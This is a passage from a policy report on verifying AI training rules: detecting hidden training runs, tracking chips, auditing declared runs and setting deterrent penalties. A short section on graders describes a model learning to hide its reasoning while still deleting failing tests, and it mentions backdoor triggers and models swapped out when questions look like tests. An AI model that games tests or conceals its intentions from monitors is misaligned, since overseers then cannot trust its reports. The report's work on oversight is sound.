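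This method shows only what a customer could have done. It works less well when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer rents from several companies that each see only part of its work. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments' help, or the companies' consent, to obtain most of the records.

A more thorough method is to account for everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator records each job and the chips and time it used. Inspectors check as many entries as they can, for instance by re-running part of a declared training run, and add up the chip time they confirm. If the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a run above the threshold, no such run took place there.

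The lower the compute threshold, the more complete the account of chip use has to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days available in 100 days. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors could rule one out by confirming how 71% of the total was used. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 290,000 chip-days, so they would have to confirm 97%.

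Even an honest declaration of training compute may be imprecise. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would then have to decide whether the extra computation was repetition or a second, undeclared run.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred can run a finished model for its users (inference). An operator could therefore connect its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for a large training run, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This would hamper image and video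 services, which need faster links, and it would stop working if developers learned to train large models over slow connections. Researchers are already making progress on that.

### Telling training from other work

An operator may refuse both a full audit and limits on its network. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of training in measurements that reveal nothing about the model itself.

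*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training from nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Its data come from 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated computing on nine models of chip. The paper's classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Training is hard to disguise completely because it includes an extra pass through the model to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer.

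Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, which included training disguised as other work. The low end is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The method also assumes that the operator cannot alter the readings. An operator that owns its chips controls all the software on them, so preventing tampering would require new security features in the hardware.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. But their probe took 10 million readings a second beside one chip, which would be impractical in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

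*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to detect training with a single meter on a whole site's power supply. In each step of training, the chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. This happens about once a second, so the building's power use pulses. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

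In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways tested to hide the pulse, the most effective concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model equally well by 93% to 267%. If the increase were the same at full scale, the hypothetical run would take 100,000 chips 168 to 319 days instead of 87.

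These figures are promising for a cheap instrument, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle can also set it off.

An alarm from such a meter can justify an inspection but not a fine, because false alarms would be too common. A false alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every site with no undeclared training. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.1% by using a full day's data, but an authority that tested 500 such sites every day would still get a false alarm about every two days.

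Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic about measurements of this kind in 2024. They thought a government could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%, which it could easily tolerate. The later experiments suggest a larger slowdown, at least where the operator doesn't control the meter. To make disguise harder, Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors briefly read the code while approved jobs were running, record those jobs' power and network use, and treat later departures from that pattern as a reason to look again. Operators would have to show their code again whenever their usual jobs changed, and many would object.

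All these methods depend on training and inference continuing to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two kinds of work converge. The overlap already causes a legal problem when a developer uses one model to write synthetic data for another. The chips are doing inference, but the EU counts that work towards its training threshold, so a classifier could label every job correctly and still miss compute that counts.

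### Data centres that nobody has reported

Koopmanschap and Barten begin their search for hidden capacity with chip ownership. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total.

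Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. That limit is high, because a million H100-equivalents could finish the hypothetical run in nine days.

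An authority that knows who owns an AI chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI keeps a catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it had identified held only 15% of the world's stock of AI chips, partly because it looked only for large and visible ones.

A large data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out.

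A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to set a lower limit. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

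The conversion from megawatts to chips is also rough. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that those 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's power figures cover only the chips, and it estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much. On that basis, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,500 H100-equivalents.

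Electricity records can supplement satellite images. AI chips run day and night, so a data centre's power use is high and flat, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load, but its records do not show what the power is used for. Utilities may also refuse to share their records with a foreign government, and they have none for a site that generates its own power.

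Other sources can point to a particular building or confirm a suspicion about one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists news reports, social media posts, inspections of suspect sites and the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect cooling machinery even underground, but they have to be close by, so they are useful only for checking a site already under suspicion.

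All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Allowing for deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say they have not investigated concealment enough and that how much an owner could conceal is very uncertain, so the finding is better read as a limit on what outsiders know than as evidence that such sites exist.

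### What a hidden site could train

The size of a site determines how long it needs to train a large model. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of it. A site with 10,000 of them then performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the length of a training run is its total number of operations divided by that speed.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time for the hypothetical run, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site |
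|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 87 days | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 868 days | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 289 days | About 8 years | About 24 years | Poor |

Satellites are fairly well suited to finding undeclared training runs above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They might miss a site with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, but such a site would need more than nine months to reach the threshold and well over two years to complete the hypothetical run. Few developers would wait that long for a model that rivals could overtake.

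A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a much poorer match for what satellites can detect. A site just large enough to be detected could pass it in a month, and a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could pass it in less than ten months.

The lower figure can still work for a reporting law like the EU's, because the companies it covers mostly train in data centres that somebody can ask about. A ban at that figure would be much harder to enforce. Some proposed treaties would go lower still. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

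Better algorithms make a fixed threshold outdated, and they also make hidden training easier each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that they cut compute needs by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a developer could match the hypothetical model after two years with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computation in 96 days instead of 868.

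Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before, so a 10-megawatt site would by then hold the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s. It could finish in about 38 days while looking no different from above. Developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so an authority cannot dismiss a site just because it is too small to train a large model alone.

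If legislators keep the threshold fixed, these trends will eventually put dangerous models below it. If they lower it to cover those models, the law will apply to sites that nobody can find. Hidden sites matter less if legislators mainly fear the most capable models, because developers with the most compute will probably still have those, and a small hidden site is unlikely to overtake them. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, a hidden site two years behind is still a threat.

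### Tracking chips from the factory

Authorities could avoid much of this search by tracking the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart recommend this because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips. Production also depends on a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

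A tracking system would register each new chip. Every seller would record the transfer, and the final owner would report the data centre where it installed the chip. Inspectors would visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If an owner had removed 5% of its chips, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. If it had removed only 1%, a sample of 100 would include one about 63% of the time, and a sample of 500 more than 99% of the time. Cameras and controls at the exits would make it harder to remove chips between visits.

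Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time the replies to estimate how far away it is. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, so the system would fail if someone extracted the key and used it in a machine elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could keep a key safe from a determined government, and estimated that more secure chips were at least two years away.

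If the system covered every new chip, authorities would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when tracking began. That search would still be large, because the system does not cover chips already in use, including the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order took a step towards a register by requiring companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, so a site with 10,000 would have been far too small to report.

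### Evidence that does not depend on the size of the site

A small site is harder to detect than a large one because it gives off less heat and uses less electricity, but an engineer who worked on a secret training run can report it whatever its size. Informants have succeeded where official monitoring failed. Iranian exiles exposed the nuclear plant at Natanz, and the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed that Israel was making nuclear weapons at Dimona.

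Employees can also provide evidence that sensors cannot. Whether a company had to notify the European Commission may depend on whether it planned to sell the model in the EU, and staff who attended the planning meetings would know. Erben and colleagues suggest letting employees of developers and cloud companies report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation, which EU law already promises in part. For treaties between states, Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum and letting international inspectors interview developers' staff. They judge that whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year, far sooner than most technical methods.

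Tips also have weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites have fewer employees and so fewer potential witnesses. Staff at a cloud company may see that a customer is using thousands of chips without knowing why. An informant may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a regulator would need to check the tip against chip registers, power data or an inspection before imposing a penalty.

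A released model's performance is another clue, wherever the model was trained. Test results improve fairly predictably with training compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate the compute from the results. If an undeclared model performed as well as models trained far above the threshold, regulators would have a reason to ask its developer for records. Better algorithms make the estimate less certain, since they can produce the same results with less compute.

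That method would not help with the hypothetical model, because the company never released it. The company's staff would be a more likely source, since some of them would have used the model every day for 180 days.

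## Checking what was done in a declared training run

Once a developer has declared a training run, the regulator no longer has to find it but still has to decide whether the declaration is true. Suppose the hypothetical developer reports its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on time and adds that it used no data on biological weapons. The regulator then has to check both the amount of compute and the claim about the data, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

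### Claims that a penalty could rest on

The table lists the claims roughly from easiest to hardest to check. A reward signal is the score that determines which of its attempts a model learns to repeat during reinforcement learning.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Chip time, size of the model and its data, electricity use | A developer can falsify several figures consistently |
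| Dates and chips used | Cloud bills, job records | A developer that owns its chips also controls the records |
| Data used | The data files, and a repeat of part of the training | A small part can go missing unnoticed |
| Reward signals used | The scoring programs and the scores they gave | Only the company has the records, and this kind of training is hard to repeat |
| No training aimed at a named dangerous capability | A complete account of all training | A few minutes' work could break the rule |
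| The model lacks the capability | Tests of the finished model | A failure may be the test's fault |

Total compute is the easiest thing to check because there are several ways to estimate it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the European Commission ask a developer for two estimates of the same run, one based on the hardware and one based on the model. For the hypothetical run, 100,000 H100s running for 87 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, so training a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes the same number.

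Honest estimates of the two kinds can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as a sign of non-compliance. A developer could therefore give a false figure of 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, in one estimate and the true figure in the other, and the gap would be little more than a factor of three. A developer that lied more carefully would falsify both estimates by declaring 15 trillion tokens and 26 days, and they would agree perfectly. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a company's own figures cannot expose this kind of fraud.

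Energy records from someone other than the developer might show how long a training run lasted. The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy use of a model. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 87 days of training would use some 290 gigawatt-hours and 26 days about 90. The electricity supplier and the owner of the data centre both know which amount was billed.

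Training data are harder to check. An inspector who has the files can search them for forbidden material, compare their statistics with those of ordinary text, or trace samples back to public sources. But a developer can disguise biological sequences as something else before training, and the inspector also has to establish that the developer trained on those files.

### Why an absence is harder to prove

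A developer can prove that it trained on a particular dataset by handing over the files and letting an inspector repeat part of the training. To prove that it never trained on another dataset, it has to show everything it did train on and show that its chips did nothing else during the whole period, since it could have done other training in any gap.

Compute accounting is good enough to rule out a large forbidden training run, but not a small violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four co-authors, covers methods for checking that 90% of a model's training data obey a rule. It does not extend this to 100%, because a developer could break a rule covering all the data with very little computing.

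Undeclared training can take very little computing. If a developer trained its finished trillion-weight model further on five million tokens about making a pathogen, perhaps 40 books' worth, this would take 3 × 10^19 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. 200 H100s could do that in about six minutes. It is uncertain whether so little text would give a model a dangerous skill, but it may be enough to improve one the model partly has. No audit of a data centre with 100,000 chips could account for what every group of 200 chips did in every six-minute period.

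It is harder still to prove that a model lacks the capability. A model can acquire a skill from ordinary scientific text without anyone intending it, so a clean training record does not prove the skill is absent. If the finished model produces a workable plan for a weapon when tested, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have asked badly. Baker and his co-authors add that a dishonest developer could plant a hidden trigger in the model, or substitute a safer model whenever a question looks like a test.

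A penalty is easier to enforce when it is triggered by a specific act or omission. An inspector who has the files can prove that a developer trained on listed material. Failure to keep a record of fine-tuning runs is even easier to prove, because the missing record is itself the offence. A legislature that mainly fears a dangerous ability could therefore punish poor record-keeping severely, but an honest, untidy company would then face the same penalty as one that destroyed the evidence.

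### Repeating part of the training

The idea of checking a training run by repeating pieces of it goes back to research on proof of learning, published in 2021 by Jia and colleagues, which asked how a developer could show that it had really trained a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit turned this into a scheme that governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or against each other. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had trained the year before.) The check works in four steps:

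1. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip itself need keep only a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the weights at regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector collects fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer shows which declared run each of them came from. A snapshot that fits no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run.
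4. The inspector picks stretches of the transcript at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The last part of the scheme is tracking chips from the factory, as described for hidden data centres, because a developer could avoid the snapshots by using unregistered chips.

Companies don't want to give the weights of their best models to any government, including their own. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have reason to trust. The developer brings in its files, the inspector's program runs on them, and little more than a verdict leaves the cluster.

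If the hypothetical developer saved 10,000 checkpoints at two bytes per weight, they would fill 20 petabytes of storage. Repeating 50 of the 10,000 training segments, chosen at random, would take 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or about 43 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. If the developer had falsified 10% of the segments, this sample would include a false one more than 99% of the time. If it had falsified 1%, the chance would drop to 39%, and the inspector would have to repeat 300 segments to raise it to 95%, which would take the cluster 260 days.

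Repeated training will not match the original exactly, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders each time and the small differences build up. The inspector therefore needs a margin of tolerance that accepts honest records but still rejects false ones. In small experiments, cheating caused much larger differences than this natural variation, but nobody has published such a comparison for a model trained on 100,000 chips.

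### Faked transcripts

A developer that has broken a rule may try to fake a compliant training record for its final weights. It could work backwards from the finished model, inventing earlier checkpoints and then making synthetic data that would move the weights from each checkpoint to the next. An inspector who reran any segment would find that the results matched the record. Shavit noted this problem and left a full solution to later research.

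A developer could also join pieces of different runs. Every segment would then be genuine except the one at the join, and a random sample of 50 of 10,000 segments would have only a 0.5% chance of including it.

Baker and colleagues collect the countermeasures proposed since, several of them from experiments that Choi and others published in 2023:

- The starting weights must come from a random process that the inspector can check, so the developer cannot choose a convenient starting point.
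- The order of the data must be random in the same checkable way. This breaks any fake that depends on feeding the model particular data at a particular moment.
- Each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the transcript puts just before it, because models briefly memorise what they have most recently seen.
- The weights should not jump suddenly between checkpoints. An inspector can run this test cheaply on all 10,000 segments, so it can find a single join.

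Training code might appear to train the model but at one point copy in finished weights hidden in the data files. Baker and colleagues suggest making developers submit the code in three parts: one that measures the model's error, one that calculates how each weight should change, and one that makes the change. The inspector can then replace the second part with their own version and check whether the result is the same.

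These defences improve on the 2023 scheme, but Baker and colleagues describe them as heuristics, and a new attack might get past all of them. They also suit pre-training much better than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data during training, so there is no fixed dataset to shuffle. Shavit noted this problem in 2023, when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. It matters more now that OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of its big bets.

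### What exists and what is only proposed

Baker and colleagues divide the possible sources of evidence into six layers, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use from outside. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. If the layers are independent, anyone hiding a violation has to evade all six.

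A chip feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither has to show the other, and then signs the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. However, its security is in doubt. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in similar products made by Intel and AMD. If the feature could not be fixed in existing chips, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

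Network taps are mostly still proposals. The links between individual AI chips are proprietary, and they carry so much data that a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk within seconds and could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems on their list were getting little or no work in early 2025. The main exceptions they name are $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025.

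| Method | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several estimates of compute | Usable now with documents that the AI Act requires | Misses figures falsified consistently |
| Cloud providers' records | Records exist, but regulators have no general right to them | Most data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own their chips |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | In use in other fields | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
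| Confidential Computing | On sale in some chips, tried in a pilot | Poor security record |
| Repeating sampled segments | Small experiments | Faked transcripts, reinforcement learning |
| Snapshots by chip firmware | Proposed | Needs firmware that the developer cannot alter |
| Trusted clusters | Proposed | Nobody has built one that rival states both accept |
| Network taps | Proposed | Volume of data, proprietary links |

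Much of the difficulty arises because Baker and colleagues assume the opponent is a government that could order its chip designers, cloud companies and developers to lie together. A domestic regulator can usually trust the chip maker's software and the cloud provider's bills, and can prosecute anyone who forges them. The methods in the top three rows of the table may therefore be enough for a domestic law on training compute, although they would be a weak basis for a treaty between the United States and China.

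### A claim about graders

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The graders are programs, often models themselves, that score answers during reinforcement learning. People often monitor a model for bad intentions by reading this reasoning. If a grader penalized a model for writing "I will delete the failing test", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and delete the test anyway.

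The claim is that something involving a reward signal did not happen. Outsiders cannot check this by using the released model, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning could look the same as one with nothing to hide.

An inspector with access to the run could check more reliably whether any grader saw the model's chain of thought. She would first need a list of every grader used and the exact input each one received, so that she could look for reasoning in those inputs. She could then take a sample of scored answers, replace each chain of thought with an unrelated one, and run the grader again. If the grader never saw the reasoning, the scores should change by no more than its usual random variation. If one scored answer in a thousand had gone to a grader that did see the reasoning, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer.

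Checking the listed graders would not reveal one that the company had left out. To look for an omitted grader, the inspector would have to repeat some of the training with the recorded scores and see whether the weights changed as they should. This is the check that works worst for reinforcement learning, so she would have to rely more on interviews with the engineers who built the system. Several of them would know about it, and they would find it difficult to all tell the same false story.

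Even a true statement that graders did not see a model's reasoning may cover less than it seems to. If engineers threw out training examples whose reasoning looked suspicious, this would affect the model much as a grader would, but the statement would not obviously rule it out. A model's final answer may also repeat parts of its reasoning, which the grader then sees. The company might not think of either as an exception.

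No law in force requires developers to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so a penalty could be based only on a rule against false statements. California's rule might not cover this claim. OpenAI could make the claim easier to enforce by writing the practice into its framework.

### Evaluators and auditors

The inspector in this example needs to be inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, assessors from outside organisations who work within the developer. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could watch a run in progress, when the graders, the data and the people who chose them are all still there, which is much easier than reconstructing the run from a transcript a year later.

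How much an evaluator helps a regulator depends on the terms agreed with the company. An evaluator who sees only finished models can test their capabilities but cannot check how the company trained them. One who needs the company's permission to publish or to talk to officials may know about a breach that no authority hears of. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become awkward. A law could address the last two problems by protecting reports to the regulator and requiring the company to give notice, with reasons, before it removes an evaluator.

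Illinois has chosen a more traditional form of access and will require audits from 2028. Their value depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who only has to compare the developer's conduct with its own published framework may spend most of the time on policies and meeting minutes. If the auditor must also reconcile the year's computing with the declared runs, they would ask the cloud provider to confirm its bills, as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. In the hypothetical case, those bills would show 100,000 chips in use for 87 days, which is far too much computing for a small experiment. This wider audit would therefore also catch some undeclared runs.

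Few people can do this work. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, advises the state to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had gone to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. Those moves were not improper, but a state that wants independent auditors will be recruiting from the same small group as the companies they audit.

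### From a flag to a penalty

All these checks make mistakes, and when breaches are rare, even an accurate check will wrongly flag many innocent developers. Nobody has measured error rates on real frontier runs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers declare 200 runs in a year and 4 of them break a rule. If the check flags 90% of the runs in breach and 2% of the compliant ones, about half of the runs it flags will be compliant.

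| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Compliant | 3.9 | 192.1 | 196 |
| Total | 7.5 | 192.5 | 200 |

On average, the check flags 7.5 runs, of which 3.6 (48%) are real breaches. A regulator that fined every flagged developer would be wrong about half the time, even though most people would call the check 98% reliable. If only one of the 200 runs were in breach, about 18% of flags would be correct.

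A flag is still useful because it cuts 200 runs to seven or eight, few enough to inspect properly. Suppose the inspection had the same error rates as the check and made its mistakes independently. About 98% of the runs that failed both would then be real breaches, but the inspection would miss another 10% of the breaches. This result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If a compliant run was flagged because the developer used unusual chips, a second test that also depends on the chips will probably repeat the error, whereas an interview or an electricity bill won't.

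Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to unclear evidence. The authority asks for an explanation, then investigates the particular site or run, then demands more intrusive access than it would normally have. In an extreme case, it can require the developer to switch off the chips during its investigation. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear plants, where inspectors who get an ambiguous result may ask for a new count of all the material. Because a recount is slow and expensive, operators have a reason to keep good records.

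Their last rung is a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. This may be reasonable between states, because no court will settle the facts, but it is hard to defend for a company under domestic law, since at 48% the authority would be charging innocent developers part of a fine for other people's breaches.

It makes more sense to penalise a developer for refusing the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear programmes can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a law could make the refusal itself a violation. The regulator would then have to prove only that it asked for the transcript and did not get it, and a developer that had followed the rules could avoid the penalty by handing the transcript over. A guilty developer would compare the penalties, so the penalty for refusing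 has to be at least as large as the penalty for the breach it might be hiding.

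## Setting a penalty large enough to deter

A developer that would rather not report a training run can weigh what it gains by staying silent against what it risks. Economists have a standard way of making that comparison, and it gives a rough minimum size for a penalty. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay) assumes that offenders make choices much as other people do. They commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In this account, offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits.

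For a company that cares only about the average amount of money it will win or lose, the penalty deters if

p × F > G

- *p* is the probability that the company ends up paying the penalty.
- *F* is the size of the penalty.
- *G* is the gain from concealment, meaning the extra profit from hiding the run instead of reporting it.

The probability *p* covers more than detection. If the chance of discovery is 60%, the chance that the regulator makes a finding is 70%, and the chance that the finding survives in court is 80%, *p* is about 34%. The gain *G* is smaller than the value of the model, because the hypothetical developer would have had the model either way. By not disclosing, it got 180 days without questions from officials and without rivals learning how far it had progressed. Suppose this secrecy was worth $300 million.

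The European Union's cap of 3% of turnover is $600 million for this company, twice its $300 million gain, so it deters only if the chance of punishment is above one half. A $1 million cap would not deter even if punishment were certain, because the company would still come out $299 million ahead. A charge of $250,000 a day, as in one of the Senate proposals, comes to $45 million over 180 days, which is also too little to deter at any chance of punishment.

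| Penalty | Most that the company could owe | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One violation at California's cap | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $250,000 a day (proposed) | $45 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million a day (proposed) | $180 million | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million a day for repeat offenders (proposed in New York) | $540 million | Above 56% |
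| 3% of turnover (EU) | $600 million | Above 50% |

Daily charges add up to a larger penalty the longer a developer conceals a training run, but the developer's gain probably grows too. A gain of $300 million over 180 days is about $1.7 million a day. If the gain keeps growing at that rate, a daily charge below $1.7 million cannot deter, however long the run stays hidden.

These figures make the European law look like a stronger deterrent than it is, since 3% is a ceiling and the Commission may fine much less. If the usual fine were $200 million, a third of the maximum, it would not deter a company even if punishment were certain. A chance of punishment above one half also looks optimistic for an undeclared run, because the Commission would have to discover the run and then show that the company meant to sell the model in Europe.

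The $300 million gain is an invented figure, and the conclusion depends on it. A developer that gained only $50 million by not reporting would have a financial reason to report under the European law if it thought the chance of punishment was above 8%. One that gained more than $600 million, perhaps by reaching a large market before its rivals, would have no financial reason to report.

### Larger fines or better detection

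Legislators can raise either the chance of conviction (*p*) or the fine (*F*). Raising *F* is much cheaper because it needs only a change in the text of the law, while raising *p* needs inspectors, lawyers and equipment. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on Becker's essay, explains that crime and the fight against it both impose losses on society, so the total loss is smallest at some amount of crime. Finding every hidden training run would mean searching every warehouse with a large cooling system. An authority that accepts some chance of missing a run can try to compensate with a larger fine.

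A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of punishment only up to a point. A 1% chance of a $30 billion fine has the same average cost as a 50% chance of a $600 million fine. But $30 billion is more than the hypothetical developer's annual turnover, and once a fine takes everything a company owns, a larger one adds no deterrence. At a 10% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to deter, which is 15% of turnover and five times the European cap.

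Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, though he noted that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why. For a company, one reason may be that the executives who decide to hide a training run expect to have left before an unlikely fine is imposed.

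Nobody can measure *p* for undeclared training with much confidence. Becker defined it as the share of offences that end in conviction. If a regulator had punished two companies, *p* would be 50% if two others had escaped and 10% if 18 had, but the regulator's files would look the same in both cases. A company's decision is affected by its own guess about *p*, which a regulator can influence by publicising inspections and the cases it wins.

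### What the condition leaves out

The company may lose more than the fine. If a finding of concealment would cost it $500 million in lost contracts, departing staff and worried investors, in addition to California's $1 million penalty, a roughly 60% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. The company would face those additional losses only if the finding were public. A government could also withdraw something the company needs, such as its supply of chips, which might cost it more than any fine.

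Most developers train more than one model, so concealment is a repeated decision. If each hidden run has a 20% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of three is 49%, and investigators who find one will look for others. Many laws also raise the penalty for a second offence. These factors increase the risk to a company that expects to be in business for years, but have less effect on one that is about to run out of money and badly needs a better model.

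The condition also treats the company as a single person. In practice, an executive might earn a bonus for a model that arrives early, while the shareholders pay any fine. Personal liability changes the executive's incentives, because a $1 million fine that would barely affect a large company could ruin the executive who chose to hide the run. New York's proposed rule that a senior officer must certify the company's filings would identify a person prosecutors could pursue.

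### Discounts for companies that confess

A regulator can learn about more breaches by charging less to companies that report their own. Suppose the hypothetical developer has already hidden its run and is wondering whether to own up. If it stays silent, it expects to lose *p* × *F*. If it confesses, it pays a discounted share *s* of the fine for certain. It saves money by confessing if

s × F < p × F, or simply s < p

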